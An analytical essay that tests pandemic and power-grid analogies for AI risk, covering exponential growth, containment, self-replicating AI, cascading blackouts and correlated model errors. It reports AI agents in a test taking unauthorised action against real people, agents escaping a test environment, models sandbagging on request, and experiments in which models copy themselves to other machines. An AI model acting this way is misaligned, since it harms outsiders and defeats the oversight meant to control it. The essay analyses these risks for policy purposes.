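A pathogen, unlike a nuclear weapon, spreads without anyone's help. People who compare AI to a pandemic conclude from this that governments should act before the harm is visible, that developers should contain dangerous AI as laboratories contain dangerous microbes, and that an AI system able to copy itself would spread like a virus. These three conclusions rest on different facts about disease, so each needs to be checked separately.

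### What a two-week delay costs

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. It plays the same part as k in a chain reaction, so an outbreak grows only if R is above 1. A simple way to calculate it is

R = contacts per day × chance of infection per contact × days infectious

Someone who meets 10 people a day, has a 5 per cent chance of infecting each of them and stays infectious for 6 days infects 3 people on average. Distancing reduces the number of contacts, masks reduce the chance of infection, and isolating the sick shortens the time they can infect others.

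If R is 3 and each round of infection takes five days, cases double roughly every three days, so after t days they have grown by a factor of 2^(t/3). A government that takes the same measures 14 days later starts with 2^(14/3), or about 25, times as many cases, for example 2,500 instead of 100. If the measures make cases halve every ten days, getting from 2,500 back to 100 takes about 46 days, which is longer than the delay itself. The formula holds only until immunity slows the spread, but governments have to decide on these measures before then.

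Waiting for visible harm before acting lets an outbreak grow, because deaths come weeks after infections. Suppose that cases double every three days and that one infected person in 100 dies, three weeks after catching the disease. The first death then suggests that about 100 people had caught it three weeks earlier. Cases have since doubled seven times, to about 12,800.

### Acting before the harm is visible

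The argument about AI is that it is also improving exponentially, so governments that wait for a disaster will act far too late. This is true only if something in AI doubles regularly and the harm grows with it.

Some abilities do double regularly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, have since exceeded both trends.

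With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a delay of 14 days lets the figure grow by about 7 per cent. Growing 25-fold, as the cases did in two weeks, would take about 22 months. The comparison therefore exaggerates the urgency if readers take it to mean that days matter. But lawmakers also work more slowly than health ministers. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the act became law in 2024. Three years at AISI's rate is more than seven doublings, or growth by a factor of about 200. The number of doublings that pass while an institution decides matters more than the number of days, and for AI laws it may be as large as it was for COVID-19.

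Growth is less closely linked to harm in AI than in an epidemic. In an epidemic, each case carries about the same risk of death until the hospitals fill up, so deaths rise in proportion to cases. A model that can complete cyber tasks twice as long doesn't do twice the damage, because the damage depends on who can use the model, how many of them attack somebody, and how quickly defenders use the same tools to fix weaknesses. Harm might stay low for years, and it might jump when a model first completes a whole attack instead of nine-tenths of one. A jump would be a good reason to prepare early, but the reason would be different from that in a pandemic, because there would be no small, growing number of cases to extrapolate from.

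The cause of the growth differs too. Each infection can cause more infections, so an outbreak continues until people stop it or too few people are left to infect. AI abilities grow mainly because companies keep spending on chips and researchers, and so far AI doesn't contribute enough to its own improvement to sustain the growth alone. In principle, a few companies could slow it by spending less. Early action also has drawbacks if the alarm is false, as the American government found in 1976 when it vaccinated millions of people against a swine flu that never spread widely.

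The best-known version of the argument is about institutions and doesn't depend on a growth rate. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, published *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* in 2020, early in the pandemic. In a "slow takeoff", as she uses the term, the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. People hoped that such a gradual change would leave time to learn from early problems, act on warning signs and agree that the danger was serious. Krakovna observed that institutions had all three opportunities with COVID-19 and that most wasted them. They had experience of SARS, but did not adapt its lessons to a virus that people could pass on without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning, and most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity. In March 2020, people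 were still calling the virus "just like the flu". She concluded that without more competent institutions, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

The comparison with pandemics is fairly persuasive as a warning, because a warning requires only that the institutions be similar. Governments that neglected cheap preparations against a familiar danger are unlikely to do better against an unfamiliar one. However, a slow AI takeoff would give them years to respond, while in early 2020 they had weeks. Their failure to stockpile masks in the decade before the pandemic is therefore better evidence of how they would handle AI than their confusion in February 2020.

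Krakovna also expected people to keep dismissing the risks of advanced AI as overblown until it was too late. That now looks too pessimistic, since the heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement in 2023, though signing it falls far short of acting on it. A later review beneath the post adds evidence on both sides. Britain delayed its lockdown against the Alpha variant for political reasons, and Britain and Canada banned travel over Omicron when it was already spreading at home. But the reviewer thought governments generally responded faster to Omicron than to the original virus, and hoped they could improve with practice, at least on warning signs like those they had already seen. By the same reasoning, small AI accidents might prepare governments for larger ones of the same kind but do little to prepare them for a new kind.

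### Escapes from the laboratory

Dangerous microbes sometimes escape from laboratories. In 2004 two researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS. Investigators blamed a batch of virus that staff had moved from a high-security laboratory to an ordinary one because they believed they had killed it. The outbreak infected nine people in all and killed one.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes the closest thing in AI to such an escape. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. Some of the AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to learn what the models could do if someone misused them.

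The staff in Beijing misjudged what was in the tube, and the testers at AISI evidently did not expect the agents to act against outsiders. If careful people make such mistakes with microbes, they will probably make them with AI too. The AISI incident also shows why containment should depend on the danger. A test in which researchers remove a model's protections needs tighter containment than everyday use, but this one ran on the open internet. AISI announced on 1 October that it had changed its test security but still had work to do.

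The comparison with pandemics is limited because an escaped virus keeps spreading after the laboratory closes, whereas an AI agent stops when its operators switch it off, unless it has left a copy elsewhere.

American guidelines define four biosafety levels, with stricter containment for more dangerous biological work. In September 2023 Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on them.

| Level | Biosafety | AI Safety Levels, 2023 |
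|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill; staff work at an open bench | Systems with no serious potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program |
| 2 | Microbes of moderate danger, such as salmonella; restricted access, and cabinets for work that could splash | Models with early signs of dangerous abilities that add little to what a search engine offers |
| 3 | Microbes that can kill when people inhale them, such as tuberculosis; inward airflow and double doors | Models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that can act on their own to a limited degree |
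| 4 | Microbes that often kill and have no proven treatment, such as Marburg virus; full-body suits with their own air supply | Anthropic had not yet defined this level |

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

Such a scheme suits microbes because people usually know how dangerous a microbe is before they work with it. A developer finds out what a model can do only by training and testing it, and the model's abilities can change afterwards. For example, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that in late 2024, adding software that let models use tools and split up their work raised the success rate on a set of programming problems by almost 40 per cent, without changing the models themselves. Models can also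 deliberately do badly on a test when told to. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests for signs that a model had done this unprompted and found none, but it acknowledges that its method could miss some cases.

Microbiologists also want to keep the microbe inside the laboratory, while AI companies sell access to their models. Anthropic therefore needed two sets of protections at level 3. The first protects the model from theft, which resembles containment. The second is meant to stop customers from misusing the model. Anthropic (2026) lists the measures it planned for this, including access controls, automatic filters and monitoring. Biosafety has no equivalent of this second set, because laboratories don't sell the public access to dangerous microbes such as Marburg virus.

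Anthropic has kept the general idea but dropped much of the form. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has a table that pairs dangerous abilities with protections, with stricter protections for more dangerous abilities. The company also still uses the levels to name protections that already exist. For example, it promises to maintain its level 3 protections, or better ones, on models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It no longer lists specific controls for future abilities because it found such lists "overly rigid". Instead, it describes what a developer should be able to argue, for instance that using or stealing the model will not make small groups much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

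This is reasonable if nobody yet knows which controls will work, but it is harder to enforce than biosafety levels. An inspector can check whether a laboratory has double doors more easily than judge whether an argument is strong enough. Anthropic notes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and it would like outside bodies to decide.

Anthropic has also changed its promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company now says that it cannot follow its strictest recommendations alone, because if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. It promises delays in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead, and says it may pause in other cases too. The biosafety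 comparison doesn't support this reasoning. Staff who handle Marburg virus wear protective suits whatever other laboratories do, because a leak from their own laboratory is dangerous either way. Anthropic's argument depends on competition between developers, so the nuclear race is the better comparison for judging it.

### AI that copies itself

A virus has to copy itself to survive, but for an AI system copying itself is only one ability among many, and researchers can test for it. AISI does so with tasks that are simplified versions of the steps a model would have to complete, from obtaining money and computers to keeping a copy running. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time across 11 of these tasks, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. These are the latest self-replication results AISI has published.

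AISI nevertheless thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. They would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing, and they did worst at the later steps, which were getting a copy onto another computer and keeping it there. AISI had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

A 60 per cent success rate on separate tasks is less alarming than it sounds, as a hypothetical example shows. If replication takes four steps and a model completes each of them 60 per cent of the time, it completes all four in about 13 per cent of attempts (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). R is then the number of attempts a copy can make before someone removes it, multiplied by 0.13. With four attempts R is about 0.5 and the copies die out, but with ten it is about 1.3 and they multiply. The tests measure only how often a model succeeds, but whether AI would spread also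 depends on how soon the owners of the computers notice.

The evidence outside AISI is mixed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the case for autonomous replication as "speculative". It relies on two studies from 2025. Pan et al. offer weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously, while Black et al. offer weak evidence that they can't. Neither study showed a model copying itself repeatedly through realistic obstacles without human help. Black et al. introduced AISI's tests, and scores on those tests have risen since.

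In May 2026 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models had copied themselves to another computer on a test network when researchers told them to. Its director, Jeffrey Ladish, said that the world was quickly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert, expressed doubts in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He pointed out that the researchers had planted weaknesses for the models to find, that moving a 100-gigabyte model through a company's network would attract attention, and that ordinary malicious software has copied itself for decades. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, also calls the threat less novel than it seems.

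O'Reilly's point about size is weaker for small models, which Anthropic studied next. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports the results, which the company released on 12 October 2026. Small models could complete many of the steps needed to spread among poorly secured household devices, such as television boxes, but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, an open model, and stronger models completed it in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some of the security. The company warned that small models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, though it expected them to spread slowly. It also warned that there would be no central way to turn them off.

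The comparison with a virus needs the most care on speed of spread, because software has no natural speed. In January 2003 Slammer, a computer worm only a few hundred bytes long, at first doubled the number of machines it had infected about every 8.5 seconds, and it reached most of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. An AI model is millions of times larger and needs a computer powerful enough to run it, so it might spread more slowly than influenza. The formula for R applies to anything that makes copies, but the values for a model can't be taken from influenza or Slammer.

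### Fixed targets, exact copies and deliberate tactics

David Manheim defended analogies against Barnett but is much more critical of this one. In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* he argues that a pathogen has a fairly fixed target, its hosts' bodies, which have evolved defences and which scientists understand better every year. AI could do harm through computers, courts, elections, power supplies or markets, and few of these have defences against it. When a commenter objected that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems, Manheim replied that those hosts change little too. Another commenter wrote that no immunologist would call immunology well understood. Manheim answered that immunologists at least have reliable, if expensive, ways to test whether a treatment works, whereas nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it.

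The other main difference Manheim identifies is institutional. Doctors and laboratories have to report certain diseases to well-known bodies, and there are standards for handling pathogens, even if people sometimes ignore them. AI had nothing similar when he wrote. California now requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but there is still no worldwide system comparable to the one for disease.

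Two further differences matter if AI copies itself: the first helps defenders and the second works against them. The first is that viruses mutate as they spread, so a vaccine may stop working, while copies of a program are normally identical. If engineers find the weakness that a program uses to get into devices, one update can protect every device that receives it. Many household devices never receive updates, which is presumably why Anthropic looked at them.

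However, a capable AI agent could change its tactics on purpose, whereas viruses mutate by chance and most mutations don't benefit them. An agent that fails to get into one device may work out why and try something else, and Anthropic warned that AI systems, unlike ordinary malicious software, could deal with devices they had not encountered before. This undermines one of the most useful results in epidemiology, that an outbreak shrinks once the immune share of the population exceeds 1 − 1/R. If R is 3, protecting a little over two-thirds of people is enough. But the formula assumes that the disease spreads more or less at random. An agent that seeks out unprotected computers could keep spreading even after the same share had been secured.

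### When does a difference matter?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to the claim in Manheim's essay that the differences between AI and biological risks were "much more compelling" than the similarities. Byrnes thought this was meaningless until someone said what the comparison was for. He wrote that he and Manheim are nearly identical if the subject is the human heart, and probably quite different if it is taste in films. A difference between two things undermines an argument only if the argument relies on their being alike in that respect.

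Manheim agreed that careful reasoners could distinguish these things, but said that most people don't. In his experience, people either compare AI with disease carefully and discuss the relevant differences, or use a bad analogy. He did not object to saying that AI progress is exponential and that COVID-19 showed the need to intervene early. He strongly opposed saying that AI poses uncontrollable risks "like pathogens do", or that governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens.

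Byrnes is right about the logic, and his test sorts the differences Manheim raises quite well. The case for acting early does not rely on a fixed target, so that objection does not weaken it. It does rely on someone counting cases, so the lack of reporting is a problem for it. The case for containment relies on laboratory staff making mistakes, which they do regardless of how many ways AI could do harm. But the claim that self-copying AI would spread like a virus relies on how the copies interact with their targets, so a fixed target, exact copies and deliberate tactics all matter to it.

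Manheim's reply is about how people talk, and his only evidence is his own experience of such discussions. It still explains why he accepts one sentence and rejects the others. A listener can't check "like pathogens do" because it doesn't specify which feature of disease is meant. The sentence he accepts names exponential growth, so a listener can compare it with figures like AISI's and find that the doubling takes months instead of days.

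## What does the comparison with power-grid failures support?

The nuclear and pandemic comparisons start from something dangerous, a weapon or a pathogen, that people have to keep under control. A power grid's lines, generators and switches do little harm on their own, but when they fail together they can leave tens of millions of people without electricity. People who compare AI to a grid usually have in mind ordinary AI systems that depend on each other or share a weakness.

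Cascades and common-cause failures are separate problems, though they often occur together. In a cascade, each part that fails overloads or disturbs others. In a common-cause failure, several parts fail because they share a flaw or an input, even if none of them affects the rest.

### Ohio, August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the north-eastern United States and Ontario where about 50 million people lived. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces it to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy operated the grid.

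At about 14:14 the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled. It had no way to signal its own failure, so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. At 14:41 the computer running the software also failed, and its programs moved automatically to a backup. The alarm software was still stalled on the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the first computer at 15:08 and believed they had solved the problem, but they did not check with the operators, and the alarms remained frozen.

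Between 15:05 and 15:42, three high-voltage lines failed. Power lines sag as they heat up, and FirstEnergy had let the trees beneath them grow too tall. Each line short-circuited when it touched a tree, and protective switches disconnected it. None of the three was carrying more than its emergency limit, and the first was at only 44 per cent. But when each line failed, its electricity immediately took other routes. After the second failure, the load on the third line jumped from about 82 per cent of its normal rating to 120 per cent.

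Other people noticed that something was wrong. A neighbouring utility phoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, and a nuclear plant later reported voltage spikes. FirstEnergy's operators trusted their outdated screens over the callers, and one of them guessed that the trouble was "somebody else's problem". The regional coordinator might have warned them, but its own analysis software was not working for most of the afternoon, partly because an analyst forgot to turn its automatic mode back on after repairing it.

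Smaller lines around Cleveland and Akron then began to fail under the extra load. At 16:05:57 a fourth large line disconnected, although it had not touched a tree. Its relay, a device that disconnects a line when it detects a short circuit, had reacted to heavy flow at low voltage as if it were a short circuit. Relays on other lines did the same, and within about seven minutes the blackout had spread across the region and 508 generating units had shut down. The task force concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented this by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about a fortieth of what the blackout eventually cut off, before the fourth line disconnected.

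Steady doubling in a chain reaction or an epidemic gives some warning. The Ohio failure gave much less, because each lost line added load to the others and made them more likely to fail, so k rose as the cascade went on. The trouble looked local for an hour, and then it spread too fast for anyone to intervene.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 spread as voltage rose in Spain, whereas in Ohio voltage had fallen as the lines became overloaded. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to a cascade of generators disconnecting because of high voltage.

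Generators help hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the energy that builds up electric and magnetic fields in equipment. If the voltage gets too high, protective devices disconnect a generator. That generator stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and the next generator disconnects. At 12:32:57 Spain lost 355 megawatts of generation near Granada, followed by 727 megawatts in Badajoz 19 seconds later and 928 megawatts across five provinces a second after that. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain and Portugal lost their entire national load, which took 16 hours to restore in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

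Some measures taken earlier that day contributed to the failure. The operators had damped oscillations in the flow of power, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raises the voltage. The voltage had at times been low during the oscillations, so they had also disconnected some of the equipment that lowers voltage by absorbing reactive power. They could only switch it back on by hand, and there was not enough time. Automatic systems cut off customers in both countries, but this could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage, because cutting demand lightens the load on the lines even more.

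| | Ohio, 2003 | Spain, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How the failure spread | Electricity from lost lines overloaded other lines | Each generator that disconnected let the voltage rise for the others |
| Time available | About an hour between the first large line and the fourth | 24 seconds between the first generators and the loss of the lines abroad |
| Effect of cutting off customers | Would have stopped the spread if done early enough | Could not stop it |
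| Similar failure in AI | One AI service goes down, and its customers switch to rivals and overload them | Trading programs stop when prices swing, and each one that stops makes prices swing more |

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls the event the first of its kind. Anyone who had prepared only for a repeat of the 2003 blackout that began in Ohio would have relied on a remedy that did not work in Spain. Someone who argues that AI could fail "like a blackout" therefore has to specify how the failure would spread before recommending a safeguard.

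### Why backups fail together

Grid operators follow the N-1 criterion, which requires that the grid be able to lose any one component, including the most important, without starting a cascade. After a loss, operators have at most 30 minutes to adjust the grid so that it could survive another. This approach works well when failures are unrelated, because two rarely happen within half an hour of each other.

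FirstEnergy's grid no longer met the criterion once the first large line failed, and the second line failed only 26 minutes later. Even operators who knew about the first failure and followed the rule exactly might have run out of time. The failures came close together because they had the same cause, which the task force explicitly identifies as the trees. Some grids prepare for losing two lines at once, for example where one lightning strike could disable both because they hang from the same towers. But planners can do this only for shared causes they have thought of.

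A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose that ten AI systems check every prescription in a hospital, and a dangerous one gets through only if all ten miss it. Each system misses it with probability 0.01. If the misses are independent, the probability that all ten miss it is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

Now suppose that all ten run on the same model and that, with probability 0.001, a flaw in the model makes every one of them miss the prescription. Then

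P(all ten fail) = 0.001 + 0.999 × 10⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.001

The shared flaw is only a tenth as likely as an ordinary miss, but it makes total failure 10¹⁷ times as likely as before. As in Ord's calculation about safety arguments, almost all of the risk comes from the chance that an assumption is wrong, in this case the assumption that the systems fail independently. Adding more systems hardly helps, because the probability of total failure is about 0.0011 with two systems and about 0.001 with ten. Testing the systems one at a time would not reveal much, because each would fail in about 1.1 per cent of cases instead of 1 per cent.

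FirstEnergy's alarms failed in this way. The backup computer protected against hardware failure, but it ran the same stalled software. A hospital that switches to a second AI service when the first breaks down has the same problem if both use the same model.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more general explanation of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought two properties make a system prone to disaster. One is complex interaction, where small faults can combine in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot understand at the time. The other is tight coupling, where each step quickly leads to the next and leaves little time to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, even if its parts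 are well made and its staff are competent. He called such accidents "normal" because they arise from the way the system works, even if they are rare.

Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but fairly simple in their interactions. The two blackouts suggest that he underestimated how complex those interactions can be. In one, two unrelated problems, stalled software and tall trees, coincided, and in Spain, measures taken to fix one problem helped to cause another.

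The task force, by contrast, concluded that the 2003 blackout was preventable and blamed FirstEnergy's poor practices, along with weak oversight. A supporter of Perrow could reply that every accident looks preventable once investigators know which small faults mattered. That reply is not very convincing for Ohio, because lines had also sagged into trees before two large blackouts in the American West in 1996, and investigators had recommended better maintenance then. It is more convincing for Spain, where nobody had an earlier case to learn from.

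Whether AI systems are prone to normal accidents depends partly on how people use them. Their interactions are often complex, since nobody can list in advance how one language model will respond to everything another might write. Tight coupling is more a matter of choice. A doctor who thinks about an AI system's advice before acting provides slack, which a company removes if it lets one AI agent place orders as soon as another forecasts demand. Perrow's argument therefore gives a reason to worry about the company's arrangement even if the doctor uses the same model.

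### The sizes of blackouts

Unlike nuclear wars, blackouts happen often enough for researchers to study their statistics. The task force notes that large disturbances are rare but more common than a normal distribution would predict. In a normal distribution, most values lie near the average, and the chance of one ten standard deviations above it is less than 10⁻²³.

The sizes of blackouts follow something closer to a power law, in which the number of blackouts larger than x is proportional to x raised to a negative power. If that power is −1, a region that has ten blackouts a year affecting at least 10,000 people would have one a year affecting at least 100,000 and one a decade affecting at least a million. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Several quiet years are weak evidence about the worst case, because most of the total damage may come from a few events that have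 not happened yet.

In *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation* (2011), Newman, Carreras, Lynch and Dobson simulated a power grid over many years as demand grew and engineers strengthened the lines that blackouts had overloaded. Growing demand used up the spare capacity and upgrades restored it, so the grid kept returning to a state in which large cascades were possible. In some simulations, measures that suppressed small blackouts made large ones more frequent. A likely reason is that small failures no longer prompted upgrades, and the grid ran closer to its limits.

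These results come from a model, but part of the mechanism is visible in real grids. The task force found that North American utilities had undertaken no major transmission projects for 10 to 15 years and had met rising demand by using existing lines more heavily.

Something similar could happen with AI if people rely on it more the longer nothing goes wrong. A company that quickly fixes every small error might conclude that it no longer needs human checks, and a rare, large error would then do more damage. This is a reasonable warning, but the evidence for it comes from grids. Nobody has shown that AI failures follow a power law, so their distribution belongs to the neutral analogy until someone measures it. The finding means that a falling number of incidents is weak evidence of safety unless the company also checks how well it would cope with a large one. It doesn't mean that companies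 should leave small errors alone.

### Many services on one model

Common-cause failures in software can be very large even when nothing spreads from machine to machine. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airlines and hospitals by crashing Windows computers, about 8.5 million of them by Microsoft's estimate. The computers crashed because they had all received the same update, not because they overloaded each other.

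AI is vulnerable to the same kind of failure because thousands of products run on a few companies' models. If a company introduces an error when it updates its model, every product that uses the new version may have that error on the same day. Using models from several companies would help only if those models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared the errors of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options per question, wrong answers picked at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even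 when they came from different companies.

This matters when one model checks another. If an error goes unnoticed whenever both models give the same wrong answer, nearly twice as many errors go unnoticed when the models agree in 60 per cent of the cases where both are wrong, instead of a third. The increase is larger if the models also tend to fail on the same questions.

The figure has limits because some wrong options are tempting to anyone, and some official answers may themselves be wrong, which would make models that answered correctly seem to share an error. A multiple-choice test also can't show how often models would fail together in a hospital or a bank. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a later study, suggests that the similarity extends beyond such tests. Jiang and colleagues gave models open-ended requests and found that different companies' models often produced strikingly similar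 answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, for example, most wrote that time is a river or a weaver. Neither study shows that the probability of a shared dangerous flaw is 0.001 or any other value, but both give reason not to assume that it is zero.

### Agents that act on each other's output

Cascades become possible when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) respond to one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the possible failures by the agents' objectives. Agents with the same objective may fail to coordinate, those with different objectives may come into conflict, and those that ought to compete may collude. The report also describes conditions that make these failures more likely, and the ones most like conditions in a power grid are networks in which errors pass from agent to agent and feedback that makes a small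 disturbance grow.

One of its examples is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. A large automated sale started the fall. As prices swung, many trading programs stopped trading to protect their owners, which left fewer buyers and pushed prices down further. This closely resembles what happened in Spain, where each generator that disconnected to protect itself made matters worse for the others. The exchange stopped the fall in one important market by automatically halting trading for everyone for five seconds.

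The 2010 case shows that automated systems can cascade, but its trading programs followed fairly simple rules, so it doesn't show how often language-model agents will. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explores the possibility with invented scenarios. In one of them, AI agents run and trade on a power grid, and the risks include herding, tacit collusion and chaotic prices. Herding could occur if, for example, 100,000 households each had an agent that charged the car when electricity was cheapest. Each agent would be making a sensible choice for its owner, but if they all chose the same minute and each car drew 7 kilowatts, demand would jump by 700 megawatts, about as much as the generation that Badajoz lost.

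Errors can also build up along a chain of agents. If one agent misreads a contract and another pays invoices based on its summary, the second agent's work may look flawless to anyone who checks only that step. FirstEnergy's operators had a similar problem, because they reasoned sensibly enough but their screens were out of date.

Darius and colleagues also argue that systemic risks depend on the field in which they arise, and that a pattern found in one field may occur in few others or none. Physical laws determine where electricity goes when a grid loses a line, but nothing comparable determines which AI agents will pick up another agent's mistake. Engineers' methods for calculating cascades therefore will not carry over to AI agents without a map of which systems depend on which.

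### Parts without goals

The most obvious difference is that the parts of a grid do not pursue goals. A relay disconnects a line when its measurements cross a threshold that an engineer set. An AI agent might look for a way around its safeguards, as OpenAI's agents did when they got out of their test environment in July 2026. Blackouts therefore provide no evidence about whether AI systems would resist correction, and someone mainly worried about loss of control will learn little from them.

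People can also restart a grid. Utilities keep some "black start" generators that need no outside power, and in 2003 they rebuilt the supply in New York and Ontario from an area in western New York that had stayed on. An AI service can be restarted too, but restarting it does not undo the payments it has made or the treatments it has recommended. Restarting also takes time, and somebody has to do the work another way until it is finished. For a hospital, the equivalent of a black start generator is staff who can still work without the AI system, and a hospital that no longer has them would be in a worse position than a city without electricity for a day.

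Another difference is that everyone notices a blackout, whereas an AI system may give bad advice for months while appearing to work normally. In this respect, the stalled alarm in Ohio is a better analogy than the blackout itself, because the operators' main problem was that nothing seemed to be wrong.

None of this weakens the argument about cascades, because cascades need no hostile intent. It requires only that connected parts respond to each other faster than people can intervene, or that they share a flaw. The relays that spread the 2003 blackout were there to protect their own lines from damage. If parts with no goals can bring down a grid, AI systems could cause a similar failure without bad goals, although goals might make the result harder to predict.

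The other two comparisons tend to draw attention away from this possibility. The nuclear comparison leads people to ask who has the dangerous system, and the pandemic comparison leads them to ask whether it has escaped. Both questions can have reassuring answers while thousands of well-behaved systems make the same mistake or react to each other's reactions. Testing a single model for dangerous abilities would not detect this, because the danger comes from how people have connected the systems.

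The grid also shows a drawback of connecting systems less tightly. Quebec came through the 2003 blackout with little disruption because it exchanges power with its neighbours through direct-current links, which do not pass on disturbances as readily as ordinary lines. The task force points out that these links cannot provide instant help when a neighbour unexpectedly loses a generator. Requiring a person's approval before one AI agent acts on another's output involves a similar trade-off. It would stop some errors from spreading but would also delay the work people connected the agents to do.

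## Does a vivid scenario make people underestimate the others?

Someone who thinks about AI mainly in terms of bombs and viruses could easily overlook a cascade of ordinary errors. Whether people really do this is a question about human judgement, and psychologists have worked on it since the 1970s. They have tested three claims that people often run together:

- People judge a vivid scenario to be more likely than it is.
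- People judge the possibilities that nobody has named to be less likely than they are.
- A remembered case changes what people recommend.

A film about a rogue AI might raise somebody's estimate of that danger without changing their estimates of others. A checklist might make people forget a danger it omits, even if nothing on the list is vivid. Raising the estimate of one danger and making people overlook another could therefore happen separately.

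### Do people overestimate dramatic dangers?

Availability means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It is often a good guide, because common events are usually easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads people when something other than frequency, such as a recent disaster or a film, makes the examples easy to recall.

The best-known evidence comes from Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. They gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters 106 pairs drawn from 41 causes of death, and asked which cause in each pair killed more Americans and by what factor. People usually picked the right cause when it was at least twice as common as the other, but they made some large mistakes. Strokes killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents together, yet only 20 per cent of the students and 23 per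 cent of the League members chose strokes. Most students thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many. Telling people about these biases and asking them to avoid such errors did not help.

Newspaper coverage seemed to explain the pattern. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a count of the deaths that two American newspapers reported over a year. The papers ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, though disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People gave higher estimates for causes whose deaths the papers reported more often, even after the researchers controlled for how common each cause really was. Slovic and colleagues acknowledge that people's worries could also influence what editors print.

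This became one of the standard findings about risk, but it has not held up well. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) searched for later studies that had recorded both people's estimates and media coverage for the same causes of death, and found two, with 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. In both studies, and in the American data from the 1970s, the media gave dramatic causes more attention than their frequency warranted, but only the Americans overestimated dramatic causes relative to undramatic ones. The pooled data were about seven times more probable if there was no such difference than if there was one. People's estimates followed the deaths they knew of among their own friends, relatives and acquaintances.

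Pachur compared the order in which people ranked the causes, so he could have missed subtler distortions. But his result still undermines the argument that films and headlines about rogue AI must have inflated people's estimates. People seem able to discount examples they know come from the media, at least if they have better evidence. They have it for heart disease and car accidents, because most people know somebody who has had one. Nobody knows a victim of an AI catastrophe, so people may rely on films after all, which would make them overestimate the danger. Or they may judge by the chatbots they have used, which make small mistakes and do no great harm, and that would make them underestimate it.

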